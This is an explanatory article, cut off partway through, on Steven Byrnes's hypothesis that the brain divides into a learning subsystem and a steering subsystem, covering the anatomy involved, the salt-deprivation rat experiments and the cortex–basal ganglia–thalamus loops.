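# Cortical–subcortical loops and the division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part

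## What is the claim that the brain has a learning part and a steering part?

The two-subsystem model is a hypothesis about where an animal's knowledge and motives come from. It proposes that most of the brain, the learning subsystem, starts without useful content and acquires it during life. The much smaller steering subsystem holds innate reactions and drives, and supplies the reward and other teaching signals that the learning subsystem learns from. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked the model out in the most detail. Critics respond that dense two-way connections join the two sets of regions, and some doubt that any large part of the brain starts out empty. Both disputes are relevant to the interface, the connections and signals through which the two subsystems would act on each other.

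### The structures involved

The cortex is the folded sheet of tissue that covers the brain's surface. Most of it is neocortex (also called isocortex), which has six layers of cells and contains areas that serve vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. The hippocampus, which stores memories of events, is a fold of thinner cortex along the sheet's inner edge.

The basal ganglia are a group of nuclei (clusters of neurons) beneath the cortex that help to select and start actions. Their main input area is the striatum, which receives fibres from almost the whole cortex. The striatum sends its output to the pallidum, which sends mostly inhibitory signals to the thalamus and brainstem. The thalamus, a paired body near the centre of the brain, relays sensory signals to the cortex and exchanges signals with it continuously. The amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, links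 sights, sounds and smells with danger and reward.

The hypothalamus is a small region below the thalamus that monitors the state of the body and controls hormones, eating, drinking, mating and aggression. Its hunger neurons, which Byrnes (2025) describes in *Re SMTM*, are an example of innate circuitry. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them, and they send fibres to parts of the brainstem and elsewhere. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and runs breathing, swallowing and many reflexes. It also contains the superior colliculus, a visual centre that turns the eyes and head towards sudden events. Most dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, and release dopamine in the striatum, the cortex and the amygdala. Many of these neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and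 less when it is worse, a pattern that theorists call a reward prediction error.

The cerebellum, behind the brainstem, makes up about a tenth of the brain's volume but contains more than half of its neurons. It adjusts the timing and accuracy of movement and also plays some role in language and thought.

### Learning from scratch as the criterion

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes sorts these structures by a single test. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He compares this to an artificial neural network with random initial weights, and to the hippocampus, whose ability to recall events is useful only once the animal has memories. Byrnes extends the idea to the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which he regards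 as more elaborate memory systems.

The model comes from work on brain-like AI, where Byrnes asks how people could safely use a machine that learns and thinks on the same principles as a human brain. Such a machine would need a reward function, the code that scores outcomes as good or bad. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he argues that the hypothalamus and brainstem do this scoring in people.

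His sorting of the main structures is as follows.

| Structure | Placement | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex, including hippocampus | Learning | Small exceptions possible, such as the olfactory bulb |
| Striatum, including nucleus accumbens | Learning | |
| Amygdala | Learning, for the most part | Part belongs with the cortex, part with the striatum |
| Cerebellum | Learning | |
| Thalamus | Mixed | Takes part in the cortex's learning, but has other functions |
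| Pallidum | Mixed | Some parts resemble the brainstem's arousal system; others could go either way |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Steering | Contain adjustable circuits, but little or no learning from scratch |

The cortex and striatum together fill about 80% of the human brain, and the cerebellum about 10%. Byrnes puts the whole learning subsystem at more than 90%. His first version, in 2022, put it at 96%, but he lowered the figure in 2024 when he took the pallidum and thalamus out of the learning subsystem. The January 2026 revision kept that boundary. The change reclassified little of the brain's volume, but the striatum's output travels through the pallidum and thalamus, so the structures that fit the scheme least well lie on one of the main routes between the learning and steering parts.

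On Byrnes's account, a brain that learns from scratch still has innate structure, so it is not a blank slate. The genome specifies the cortex's learning rules, the rules by which it computes its outputs, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. He would count the cortex as learning from scratch even if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, as long as each started without useful content. The learning also doesn't have to be about the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The bird would learn to sing by trial and error, and an observer would rightly call the resulting song instinctive.

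Plasticity, the ability of neural connections to change lastingly, is much broader than learning from scratch, and the steering subsystem has plenty of it. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, and one in the rat that increases the appetite for salt after repeated deprivation. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned, and can correct them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes treats these as a few adjustable quantities inside a circuit whose purpose is already fixed. A learning algorithm in his sense may have millions of such quantities, and would probably perform better with more. He concedes that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds in principle, but says that every example he has met clearly belongs to one or the other.

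### How the model differs from the triune brain

Byrnes admits that his division resembles an older account of the brain, which some readers may know from popular neuroscience, but he rejects that account. In the 1960s and 1970s, Paul MacLean described the human brain as three layers that evolution added in turn: a "reptilian" core of brainstem and basal ganglia, a "limbic" system for emotion, and the neocortex on top. Neuroscientists have discarded this account because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers.

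MacLean grouped brain parts by their supposed age, while Byrnes groups them by how they come to have useful content, and the groupings do not match. MacLean placed the striatum with the brainstem, and the hypothalamus with the hippocampus. Byrnes puts the striatum and hippocampus on the learning side, and the hypothalamus and brainstem on the steering side. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the neuroscientists Chen and Macosko (2026) adopt Byrnes's two names and call the division computational rather than phylogenetic. They note that both subsystems are ancient, since the ancestor of all vertebrates had a hypothalamus and a pallium, the forerunner of the cortex, and even the fruit fly has a learning centre. They also reject the idea that the steering subsystem serves only "base" urges, and place compassion, social bonding and curiosity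 among its innate drives.

### Support for the hypothesis, and the case against it

Byrnes offers four reasons to believe that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. The reason he finds most persuasive is that he has assumed this for years while trying to explain findings across neuroscience and psychology, and the explanations have gone well. Others will find that hard to weigh because he is judging his own explanations.

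Evidence from newborns comes closer to testing this claim. If the learning subsystem starts out useless, then whatever a newborn does well without practice must come from elsewhere, chiefly the brainstem and hypothalamus. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. He acknowledges that such evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have disputed for decades whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, and by three months a baby has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

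His third reason is that the cortex is similar from place to place. Adult areas do very different things, so if they all run roughly the same algorithm, those differences must come largely from the inputs each area receives and what it is trained on.

The last argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways before passing them on. If their fine wiring is random, natural selection could not have set the right downstream connections in advance, so the cells downstream must learn what the output means before they can use it. Byrnes adds that a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the wiring of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. This is the most specific of the four arguments, and I think it would be the hardest to evade if the wiring were random everywhere. But the direct evidence he cites for random wiring comes from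 fruit flies, and he is unsure about vertebrates.

Several writers hold related views. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now heads Convergent Research, endorses the model in an essay for the magazine Asterisk but calls it "far from validated in its details". He told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that it is very speculative and that it is hard to name the next experiment. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain theorist, also separates a general learner from an older part that holds drives, but he draws the line at the edge of the neocortex, which he estimated in an interview with Kawasaki fills 70% of the brain. His "old brain" therefore includes the striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, all of which Byrnes counts as learners. *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by Ellis and Solms, distinguishes "hard-wired"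 from "soft-wired" parts and argues that the neocortex cannot contain innate cognitive modules. Byrnes considers the book the closest match to his own view.

In his account, the other side includes evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that natural selection gave the mind specialised cognitive modules. It also includes Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as probabilistic programs. Researchers who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" also reject the hypothesis, because they accept that the cortex learns but think it starts with useful settings.

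A reader who debated Byrnes in the comments on his post pointed out that neurons in an animal's visual cortex respond selectively to edges of particular orientations even when experimenters keep its eyelids shut from the start. The reader argued that evolution had time to prepare the cortex for edges, which have been part of every visual scene since eyes evolved, and that this preparation would help an animal because learning everything would take time it could not spare. The reader also doubted that a brain has any moment of "initialisation", since growth and refinement go on together.

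Byrnes partly answers this by remarking that learning can begin in the womb, where spontaneous waves of activity in the retina might serve as practice data. Orientation selectivity before sight would then be learned. But if the genome arranges the practice data as well as the learning rule, it largely specifies the result, and the contrast between innate and learned content becomes less sharp. The finding is less of a problem for the criterion itself, which concerns outputs that help the animal, because a neuron tuned to edges does not yet guide any behaviour. A patch of cortex that produces adaptive behaviour before any learning would be a stronger counterexample. The reader's observation that animals can move about competently almost as soon as their eyes open comes close to this, although the superior colliculus might be responsible.

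### Three meanings of a clean interface

People who accept the criterion can still disagree about whether the two subsystems have a clean interface, because "clean interface" can mean three things. It can mean an anatomical boundary, with the learning subsystem on one side and the steering subsystem on the other. It can mean that a small, identifiable set of connections carries all the signals between them. Or it can mean that each subsystem performs a different kind of computation, wherever its cells lie and however many fibres join the two.

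A clear boundary, narrow channels and distinct roles can each exist without the others. For example, anatomists can precisely locate the border between the first and second visual areas of the cortex, because a visible stripe of fibres in the first area stops there. But the channels between the two areas aren't narrow, since dense connections cross the border in both directions, and their roles aren't distinct on Byrnes's view of the cortex, which holds that both areas run much the same algorithm.

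Two parts of a system can be linked only by a narrow channel even if they occupy the same area and do the same job. For example, two telephone companies could serve alternate houses on the same streets and exchange calls at a single switching station, where an engineer could monitor everything that passes between them. Parts can also have distinct roles without being in separate places or linked only by narrow channels. The cortex's excitatory and inhibitory neurons are intermingled and densely connected, but excitatory neurons make their targets more likely to fire and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to.

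Byrnes's model depends most on the two parts having distinct roles. He draws an anatomical boundary between them but allows for exceptions. The substantia nigra, which contains many dopamine neurons, is an awkward one because it belongs to the basal ganglia by its connections and to the brainstem by its position. As for narrow channels between the parts, Macmillan's textbook diagram *Funneling Signals* shows many inputs from the frontal lobes and limbic system converging on the hypothalamus, which controls the brainstem circuits for motivated behaviour. The diagram shows signals in only one direction. Byrnes's proposal also needs many channels, so the interface may not be narrow, though it could still be orderly. Marblestone reports that the proposal includes perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, called Thought Assessors, each paired with a signal from the steering subsystem.

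Dense two-way wiring, which critics such as the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa strongly emphasise, is therefore most directly evidence against the idea that the two systems communicate through narrow channels. Chen and Macosko describe the systems as tightly coupled and interacting in both directions, and see no conflict between this and a difference in role. Evidence against distinct roles would have to be different, such as a striatal circuit that organises useful behaviour before any learning, or a large general-purpose learning algorithm in the hypothalamus.

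## Where would the two parts meet if the claim is right?

In Byrnes's model, the two subsystems meet in many small loops. Each loop starts at a Thought Assessor, a learned predictor that usually lies in the striatum or amygdala. The Thought Assessor sends its output to an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which sends back a teaching signal, often through dopamine neurons.

The loops are meant to solve a wiring problem. Some of the ideas in an adult's cortex ought to affect the body. The thought of lunch, for example, should start digestion. But if the cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify which neurons will represent lunch, because they will differ from one brain to the next. An innate circuit for digestion therefore has nothing fixed in the cortex to connect to. A Thought Assessor gives the circuit something fixed to connect to. The genome determines where the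 Assessor's output goes and which teaching signal it receives, and the Assessor learns from experience which patterns of cortical activity to respond to.

### Guesses going down, teaching signals coming back

The exchange begins when the cortex forms a "thought", Byrnes's term for everything a person is perceiving, remembering and planning at that moment. Each Thought Assessor receives this activity and sends a single number down to innate circuits. One assessor predicts whether a sweet taste is coming, another whether the person is about to cry, and another whether the body will release the stress hormone cortisol. Byrnes calls the set of predictions a scorecard. The innate circuits combine the scorecard with their own information about pain, hunger and taste, and then release hormones or trigger reflexes. They also send each Thought Assessor the value it should have predicted.

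One of the guesses, the estimate of valence, has a much wider effect than the others. Valence is Byrnes's word for how good or bad the current thought is, all things considered. The steering subsystem sends a final valence to the cortex, which keeps the thought and acts on it if the valence is positive, and drops it if the valence is negative. Someone who goes upstairs for a sweater keeps climbing because the valence guess stays positive all the way, although the warmth comes only at the end. Byrnes calls the other guesses visceral predictions.

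If the steering subsystem got all its information from these guesses, it could not correct them, so it needs senses of its own. It also needs them for innate reactions. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, because such a shape often means a diving bird. Byrnes argues that the genome could not attach this reaction to the visual cortex, for the same reason that it could not attach digestion to the idea of lunch. It can attach the reaction to the superior colliculus, where the detector is innate. Taste signals similarly go both to the cortex and to a nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited the brain's double sensory systems as an example of clumsy design by evolution, but in Byrnes's model each system does a job that the other can't.

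One compromise proposed in the comments on Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* is that the genome might preset some of a predictor's connections, so that an animal flinches from a blow at birth and flinches more accurately with practice. This can't work if everything upstream of the predictor learns from scratch, because the preset connections would have nothing stable to attach to. But that premise is the point in dispute, and a predictor that also received raw sensory signals would avoid this problem.

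### Accepting or overriding a guess

Byrnes explains the learning with a toy model of digestive enzymes. Food digests faster if the enzymes are ready before the first bite, so a predictor that has learned the signs of a coming meal is useful. An innate circuit receives the predictor's output and usually lets it set how much enzyme the body makes. If there is food in the mouth and too little enzyme, the circuit overrides the output and increases production. It also overrides the output if the body has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come.

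In either case, the value that the circuit settles on returns to the predictor as its teaching signal. The predictor then corrects its output by a fraction of the error, known as the learning rate:

new output = old output + learning rate × (teaching signal − old output)

The following example uses invented numbers, with a learning rate of 0.5 and with 1.0 standing for full enzyme production.

| Event | Old output | Teaching signal | Error | New output |
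|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food arrives, override | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Food arrives again, override | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Nothing changes, guess accepted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| No food for a long time, override | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

While the circuit accepts the guess, the teaching signal is a copy of the output, so the error is zero even if the output is badly wrong. This means the predictor learns nothing from a long period of acceptance in unchanging surroundings. It learns whether food actually arrives only from overrides. Suppose the circuit overrides the guess on every occasion, setting the teaching signal to 1 if food arrives and to 0 if it doesn't, and food arrives on a share q of occasions. If the output is p, the average error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)(0 − p) = q − p. The output therefore drifts towards q, so if food comes three times out of four, the output will end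 up at about 0.75.

When thoughts or surroundings change, the predictor can also learn from an accepted guess, because the teaching signal trains the output from a moment earlier (0.3 seconds in Byrnes's example). Suppose the output is 0.2 just before a waiter appears with a plate and 0.8 just after. The circuit accepts the 0.8 and uses it as the target for the earlier output, which rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Expectations pass back this way from a meal to the signs that precede it, as they do in temporal-difference learning, a standard method in AI. Byrnes doesn't think they have to move back a fraction of a second at a time over thousands of lunches, because the idea "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite. A predictor that learns to respond to that idea at the table will also respond to it on the bus.

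Byrnes takes a real-life example from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for more than ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared for good. On Byrnes's reading, the fear predictors kept firing and the innate circuits kept accepting their output, until one circuit overrode them because nothing was happening. The story fits this reading, but the only evidence of an override is the recovery that the override is supposed to explain. Byrnes also says that he has worked through the toy model only in his head, without simulating it. He expects real circuits to blend the guess with the innate signal rather than switch cleanly between them.

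The learning subsystem also has more influence over the overrides that train it than the toy model suggests. A circuit may override one guess because it has accepted others. For example, someone lying alone in bed can laugh at a memory. In Byrnes's account, the pleasure of laughing is an override, even though nothing outside the person has caused it.

### The salt experiment

The steering subsystem may need only the valence guess, a single learned value, from above. Robinson and Berridge (2013) provide the main evidence against this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, the rat then received a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall preceded a squirt of sugar solution,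 and a third lever preceded nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, but treated the other two levers as before. Some days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever no longer attracted them and partly repelled them again.

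A single learned value can't easily explain this result. Every squirt of salt had been disgusting, so the learned value of the lever was negative, and no rat had tasted salt while short of sodium before the test. If the steering subsystem had received only a signal meaning "bad", it could not have distinguished salt from any other unpleasant thing, so a sodium shortage would have given it no basis for reversing the signal. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem received at least two guesses, including a negative valence guess and a visceral prediction that salt was coming, which was the same whether or not the rat was short of sodium. In his account, an innate circuit combined the expected salt with the shortage and overrode the valence guess with a positive value.

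This inference would be stronger if one lever had predicted a different unpleasant taste, such as bitterness. The results don't directly show that a sodium-starved rat would still avoid a cue for that taste. It probably would, but only that result would rule out a general reversal in which everything bad becomes attractive.

Recordings in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* support the returning half of the loop. In rats with normal sodium levels, the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons fell below baseline when the animals tasted salt. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. The likely teaching signal therefore depends on the body's state as well as the taste. However, these were responses to salt in the mouth, and a cue might have a different effect.

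Berridge himself explains the rats' behaviour differently. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) agree that the rats must have remembered both that the lever meant saltiness and that it had been bad. They propose that the lever calls up the memory of saltiness, and the brain then works out what saltiness is worth in its present state. They call this "model-based" evaluation because it uses a representation of the outcome, but acknowledge that nobody has yet written a full algorithm for it.

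An earlier formula, in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), uses a factor called kappa to represent the state of the body. In one version, the brain adds the logarithm of kappa to a cue's learned value. Kappa is 1 in the state in which the animal was trained, so its logarithm is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. As an invented example, if the learned value were −2 and sodium shortage raised the logarithm to 5, the cue would be worth 3. Dayan and Berridge concede that this describes the reversal without explaining how the brain produces it. The increase must apply only to the salt lever, or the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too. Some other process must therefore have already identified which lever predicted salt.

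Byrnes objects that the term "model-based" covers two different things, a model of the world that the cortex has learned and an innate rule in the hypothalamus. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about where the expected salt and the bodily need are combined. If they are combined in the learning subsystem, it could send down a single revised value, and the experiment would not show that anything more crosses the interface. But rats that had never been short of sodium could not have learned from experience that salt is good in that state. The learning subsystem would have to contain this information innately, which contradicts the hypothesis that it learns from scratch.

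Evidence from the brain doesn't settle where the two parts would meet. In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that accumulates in recently active neurons. The salt lever and sodium shortage together sharply raised Fos in the nucleus accumbens, which Byrnes counts as learning, and in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons, which he counts as steering. Fos takes too long to build up to show which area changed first. Fos also rose in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area that other studies link to valuing outcomes, but not by a statistically significant amount. Dayan and Berridge add that, in a 1982 study by Wirsig and Grill, rats without a neocortex still changed their response to learned cues when they needed salt. The neocortex is therefore not necessary for the change, although the striatum or amygdala might be.

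Byrnes raises another explanation, which would preserve the idea of a single learned value. The rats may have been slightly short of sodium occasionally while growing up, and their feed probably tasted a little salty. Their valence predictor could then have learned that salt is good during a shortage and extended that rule to a much stronger taste and a much greater need. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking. One way to test it would be to raise rats on a diet that never lets their sodium fall.

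### When the information fails to cross

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats sometimes fail to make this kind of adjustment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then disconnected both devices and tested the rats when they were thirsty. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although sugar water, unlike dry pellets, would have helped with thirst. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

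In Byrnes's account, the inexperienced rats' learning subsystem could predict sugar water, and their steering subsystem had an innate preference for drinking when thirsty, but no visceral prediction of drinking reached the steering subsystem in time. He suggests that visceral predictions fade quickly when a few seconds or steps separate an action from its result, whereas the valence guess spans much longer gaps. In these experiments, the rats had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and push open its flap before they could drink.

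The rats' use of the flap offers some support for this. In an early version of the experiment, rats that had trained while hungry but were now full kept pressing the lever eagerly but seldom went on to open the flap. Their bodily state affected the action closest to the food and not the earlier one. A different explanation, which Dayan and Berridge attribute to Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, is that the rats could work out the new value of the outcome but were unsure of it, so they followed old habits until they had tasted it again.

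If Byrnes is right, these failures are better evidence for a boundary than the success with salt. An animal whose brain parts shared all their information should have pressed the lever for sugar water immediately. But his framework can explain both an immediate adjustment, if a visceral prediction crossed the boundary, and the lack of one, if the prediction faded. Testing it therefore requires an independent measure of when predictions fade. Byrnes considers experiments of this kind an indirect way to learn about the brain, and puts more trust in studies that trace connections or stimulate particular cells.

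### What anatomists should find

Byrnes's model makes fairly specific predictions that such studies could test. He places most Thought Assessors in the medium spiny neurons, the main cell type of the striatum, which he defines broadly to include the lateral septum and part of the amygdala. The cells that produce the valence guess would occupy a large share of this tissue, perhaps a fifth in rodents. The dozens to hundreds of visceral predictors would be packed into small parts of the amygdala, the septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens. Some cells in the cortex may also act as Thought Assessors and send their guesses directly to the steering part.

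Each visceral predictor should send its output to its own target in the steering subsystem and receive its own teaching signal, often from that same target. For example, if one group of amygdala neurons controls goosebumps, it should do so in everyone, with the same output and teaching signal. What triggers those neurons would vary with what each person has learned.

For the valence guess, Byrnes relies on the well-known circuits that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back. His evidence for the visceral predictors is more scattered. He cites a 2023 paper by Lischinsky and colleagues, which described two groups of amygdala neurons that had different embryonic origins, became active in different situations and connected to different downstream cells. Other researchers have described dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when something unpleasant happens. These neurons project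 to five regions, and Byrnes places visceral predictors in four of them. That would make sense if the freezing predictor has to learn from a fright that freezing was called for. Fruit flies also have an array of small learning modules that use dopamine as the teaching signal.

All of this fits the model, but none of it traces a complete loop. To do that, researchers would need to follow one group of predictor neurons to its target and find the dopamine neurons that project back. They would then need to show that silencing those dopamine neurons stops the animal from learning that one reaction and no others. Byrnes says he doesn't have "super-solid evidence either way".

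The region's outputs don't look like an orderly set of dedicated connections either. The neuroanatomist Lennart Heimer and colleagues reported in 2008 that fibres from the core of the nucleus accumbens travel in tight bundles and end in particular structures. Fibres from its shell and from the extended amygdala, where most of the visceral predictors should be, spread out loosely and seem to make contacts all along their route, including in places with no clear organisation. Heimer and colleagues found it hard to imagine how such outputs could direct purposeful behaviour, though they presumed the outputs have an order that anatomists can't yet see. Byrnes thinks hundreds of cell groups with hundreds of targets would produce this kind of tangle. But a system that broadcast one general signal to many places could look much the same, so the tangle is weak evidence for either view.

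In 2024 Byrnes also revised his account of where the parts of the loop are, after deciding that much of his 2022 version was wrong. He dropped one piece of evidence about the variety of dopamine neurons after Daw corrected him. His computational scheme stayed almost the same, which suggests that the anatomical evidence has not constrained it very much so far.

A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might arise from the way the cortex and its neighbours are organised, and not from the hypothalamus or brainstem. Byrnes also conceded in his reply that if a connection from a point in the upper brain to a point in the brainstem does something specific and important, it is "a little bit arbitrary" which side it belongs to. In the cases he had seen, it made more sense to assign the circuit to the brainstem and hypothalamus. This hardly affects the claim that the two subsystems have different roles,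 since a connection can carry a learned guess to an innate circuit whichever side it is assigned to, but it is a greater problem for an anatomical boundary. If Byrnes could assign any innate circuit to the steering side after someone had found it, no such discovery would count against the boundary he draws, so he would need to say in advance which side each connection belongs to.

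## How do the loops through cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus work?

Each loop runs from the cortex through the striatum, an output nucleus and the thalamus, then back to the cortex. The first and last connections are excitatory, and the two between them are inhibitory. Activity in the striatum can therefore increase activity in the thalamus by reducing the output nucleus's inhibition of it. Byrnes relies on these loops for the valence guess, an estimate of how good the current thought is, so their layout affects where a boundary between a learning and a steering subsystem could run.

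### One lap of the loop

Cells in the cortex release the transmitter glutamate, which excites the medium spiny neurons of the striatum. These neurons release GABA, which inhibits cells in the two output nuclei, the internal pallidum and the substantia nigra pars reticulata (the reticulata, from here on). The reticulata lies next to the part of the substantia nigra that contains dopamine neurons, but its own output cells release GABA.

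| Connection | Transmitter | Effect on the next cell |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex to striatum | Glutamate | Excites |
| Striatum to output nuclei | GABA | Inhibits |
| Output nuclei to thalamus | GABA | Inhibits |
| Thalamus to cortex | Glutamate | Excites |

Anatomists confirmed the early links of this chain under the electron microscope. Smith and Bolam, in *The neural network of the basal ganglia*, describe cortical fibres that synapse on medium spiny neurons, which in turn synapse on output neurons. Dopamine fibres from the midbrain reach the same medium spiny neurons, so dopamine can change how strongly a cortical signal passes through. Byrnes's model requires a teaching signal to reach the cells that receive the cortical activity, and this arrangement would allow that.

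The output cells fire continuously, even when the animal is doing nothing, and so inhibit the cells they project to. When medium spiny neurons fire, they silence some of the output cells, which lets the thalamic cells they were inhibiting respond to excitatory input. Physiologists call this disinhibition.

Releasing the thalamus from inhibition does not itself excite it. In mice, *Convergence of inputs from the basal ganglia* found that some cells in the motor thalamus receive both inhibition from the basal ganglia and excitation from the motor cortex and cerebellum. The basal ganglia may therefore act partly as a gate on signals from elsewhere, in addition to returning signals to the cortex.

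### Direct, indirect and hyperdirect pathways

The chain in the table is the direct pathway. Its two inhibitory steps cancel, so more activity in the striatum leads to more activity in the thalamus. When the chain returns to the cortical cells that started it, it creates positive feedback, which could keep a pattern of cortical activity going.

The indirect pathway is longer. Other medium spiny neurons inhibit the external pallidum, which normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, a small body below the thalamus. The subthalamic nucleus then excites the output nuclei more, and they inhibit the thalamus more strongly. This route has three inhibitory steps, so activity in the striatum leads to less activity in the thalamus. The external pallidum also inhibits the reticulata directly, and this shorter path has the same effect.

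The hyperdirect pathway bypasses the striatum. Motor and premotor areas of the cortex excite the subthalamic nucleus, as the review *Cerebellum in Levodopa-Induced Dyskinesias* describes, and the nucleus excites the output nuclei. The only inhibitory step is from the output nuclei to the thalamus, so this pathway also reduces thalamic activity. Because it has few steps, it could hold an action back before the slower routes through the striatum take effect.

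The following example uses invented numbers. An output cell fires 60 times a second at rest. A thalamic cell receives enough excitation from other sources to fire 70 times a second, but each spike of the output cell cancels one of its spikes:

thalamic rate = other excitation − output rate (and never below zero)

| Event | Other excitation | Output cell | Thalamic cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 70 | 60 | 10 |
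| Direct pathway lowers output by 40 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Indirect or hyperdirect pathway raises output by 10 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Direct lowers output by 40 while indirect raises it by 10 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Direct lowers output by 40, but there is little other excitation | 15 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the direct pathway has released the thalamic cell from inhibition, but the cell still doesn't fire because it receives almost no excitatory input.

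Damage to the subthalamic nucleus can cause involuntary movement, as expected from these excitatory and inhibitory connections. In 1927, J. P. Martin reported a patient with a lesion there who had hemichorea, involuntary jerking on one side of the body (recounted in Emmi, Antonini and colleagues, 2020, *Anatomy and Connectivity of the Subthalamic Nucleus in Humans and Non-human Primates*). Without the nucleus, the output cells lose a source of excitation and inhibit movement less. Parkinson's disease has the opposite effect. Dopamine normally promotes activity in the direct pathway and reduces it in the indirect one, so when dopamine neurons die, the indirect pathway becomes too active and movement becomes difficult.

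### From a funnel to parallel loops

Alexander, DeLong and Strick (1986), in *Parallel Organization of Functionally Segregated Circuits Linking Basal Ganglia and Cortex*, proposed that at least five circuits run side by side through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. One serves limb and face movement, one serves eye movement, and the other three return to the dorsolateral prefrontal, lateral orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate areas of the frontal lobe. Each has its own part of the striatum, the output nuclei and the thalamus. Until about 1980, many neuroscientists thought the basal ganglia funneled signals from the whole cortex to the motor cortex.

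Alexander and colleagues proposed that each circuit contains a smaller version of the funnel. The motor circuit, for example, collects signals from the motor cortex, the somatosensory cortex (which represents touch and body position) and two premotor areas, but returns them only to the supplementary motor area, which is one of the two premotor areas. The chain that begins and ends in the supplementary motor area is a closed loop, while the chains from the other three areas are open loops because they don't return to where they began. Alexander and colleagues thought that every circuit combined both kinds of loop, and they expected others to find more circuits.

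The physiological evidence was best for the motor circuit. In monkeys, cells that respond to leg, arm and face movements occupy separate zones of the putamen, the part of the striatum in this circuit, and weak electrical stimulation of a zone moves the matching body part. But when a monkey moved in response to a signal, cells in the putamen and pallidum usually began to fire after those in the motor areas of the cortex. Alexander and colleagues inferred that the basal ganglia don't start such movements, though they may help set the speed and size of the movements.

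The anatomical evidence for whole loops was less direct. Alexander and colleagues assembled most of them from separate studies that each traced one or two links, and had to assume that different laboratories used the same names for the same places. They warned that data were scarcest for the connections from the output nuclei to the thalamus, where the circuits are packed most tightly. Their scheme nevertheless became standard. The review *What can clinical disorders involving the basal ganglia tell us*, written nearly four decades later, still lists five loops and sorts them into motor, associative and limbic (emotional and motivational) groups.

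Treatment of Parkinson's disease provides some evidence that the non-motor circuits matter in people. Surgeons place electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus to improve movement. In one review that Emmi and colleagues cite, 41% of 1,389 patients with electrodes on both sides had cognitive problems afterwards, 8% had major depression and 4% showed signs of hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood. Emmi and colleagues suggest that the current may reach the parts of the nucleus that belong to associative and limbic circuits. But the disease also affects thought and mood, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much the stimulation contributed.

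### Tracing the loops in the mouse

In *The mouse cortico–basal ganglia–thalamic network*, Foster, Barry and colleagues (2021) followed the wiring around the loop. Members of the group had already divided the main part of the mouse striatum into 29 domains according to the cortical areas that project to each. They injected every domain, and three parts of the nucleus accumbens, with tracers, which fill a cell's outgoing fibre and make it visible. From 36 representative injections, they mapped where the fibres ended in the external pallidum, on the indirect pathway, and in the reticulata, on the direct pathway. They used other injections to trace the reticulata's fibres to the thalamus and the thalamic fibres back to the cortex.

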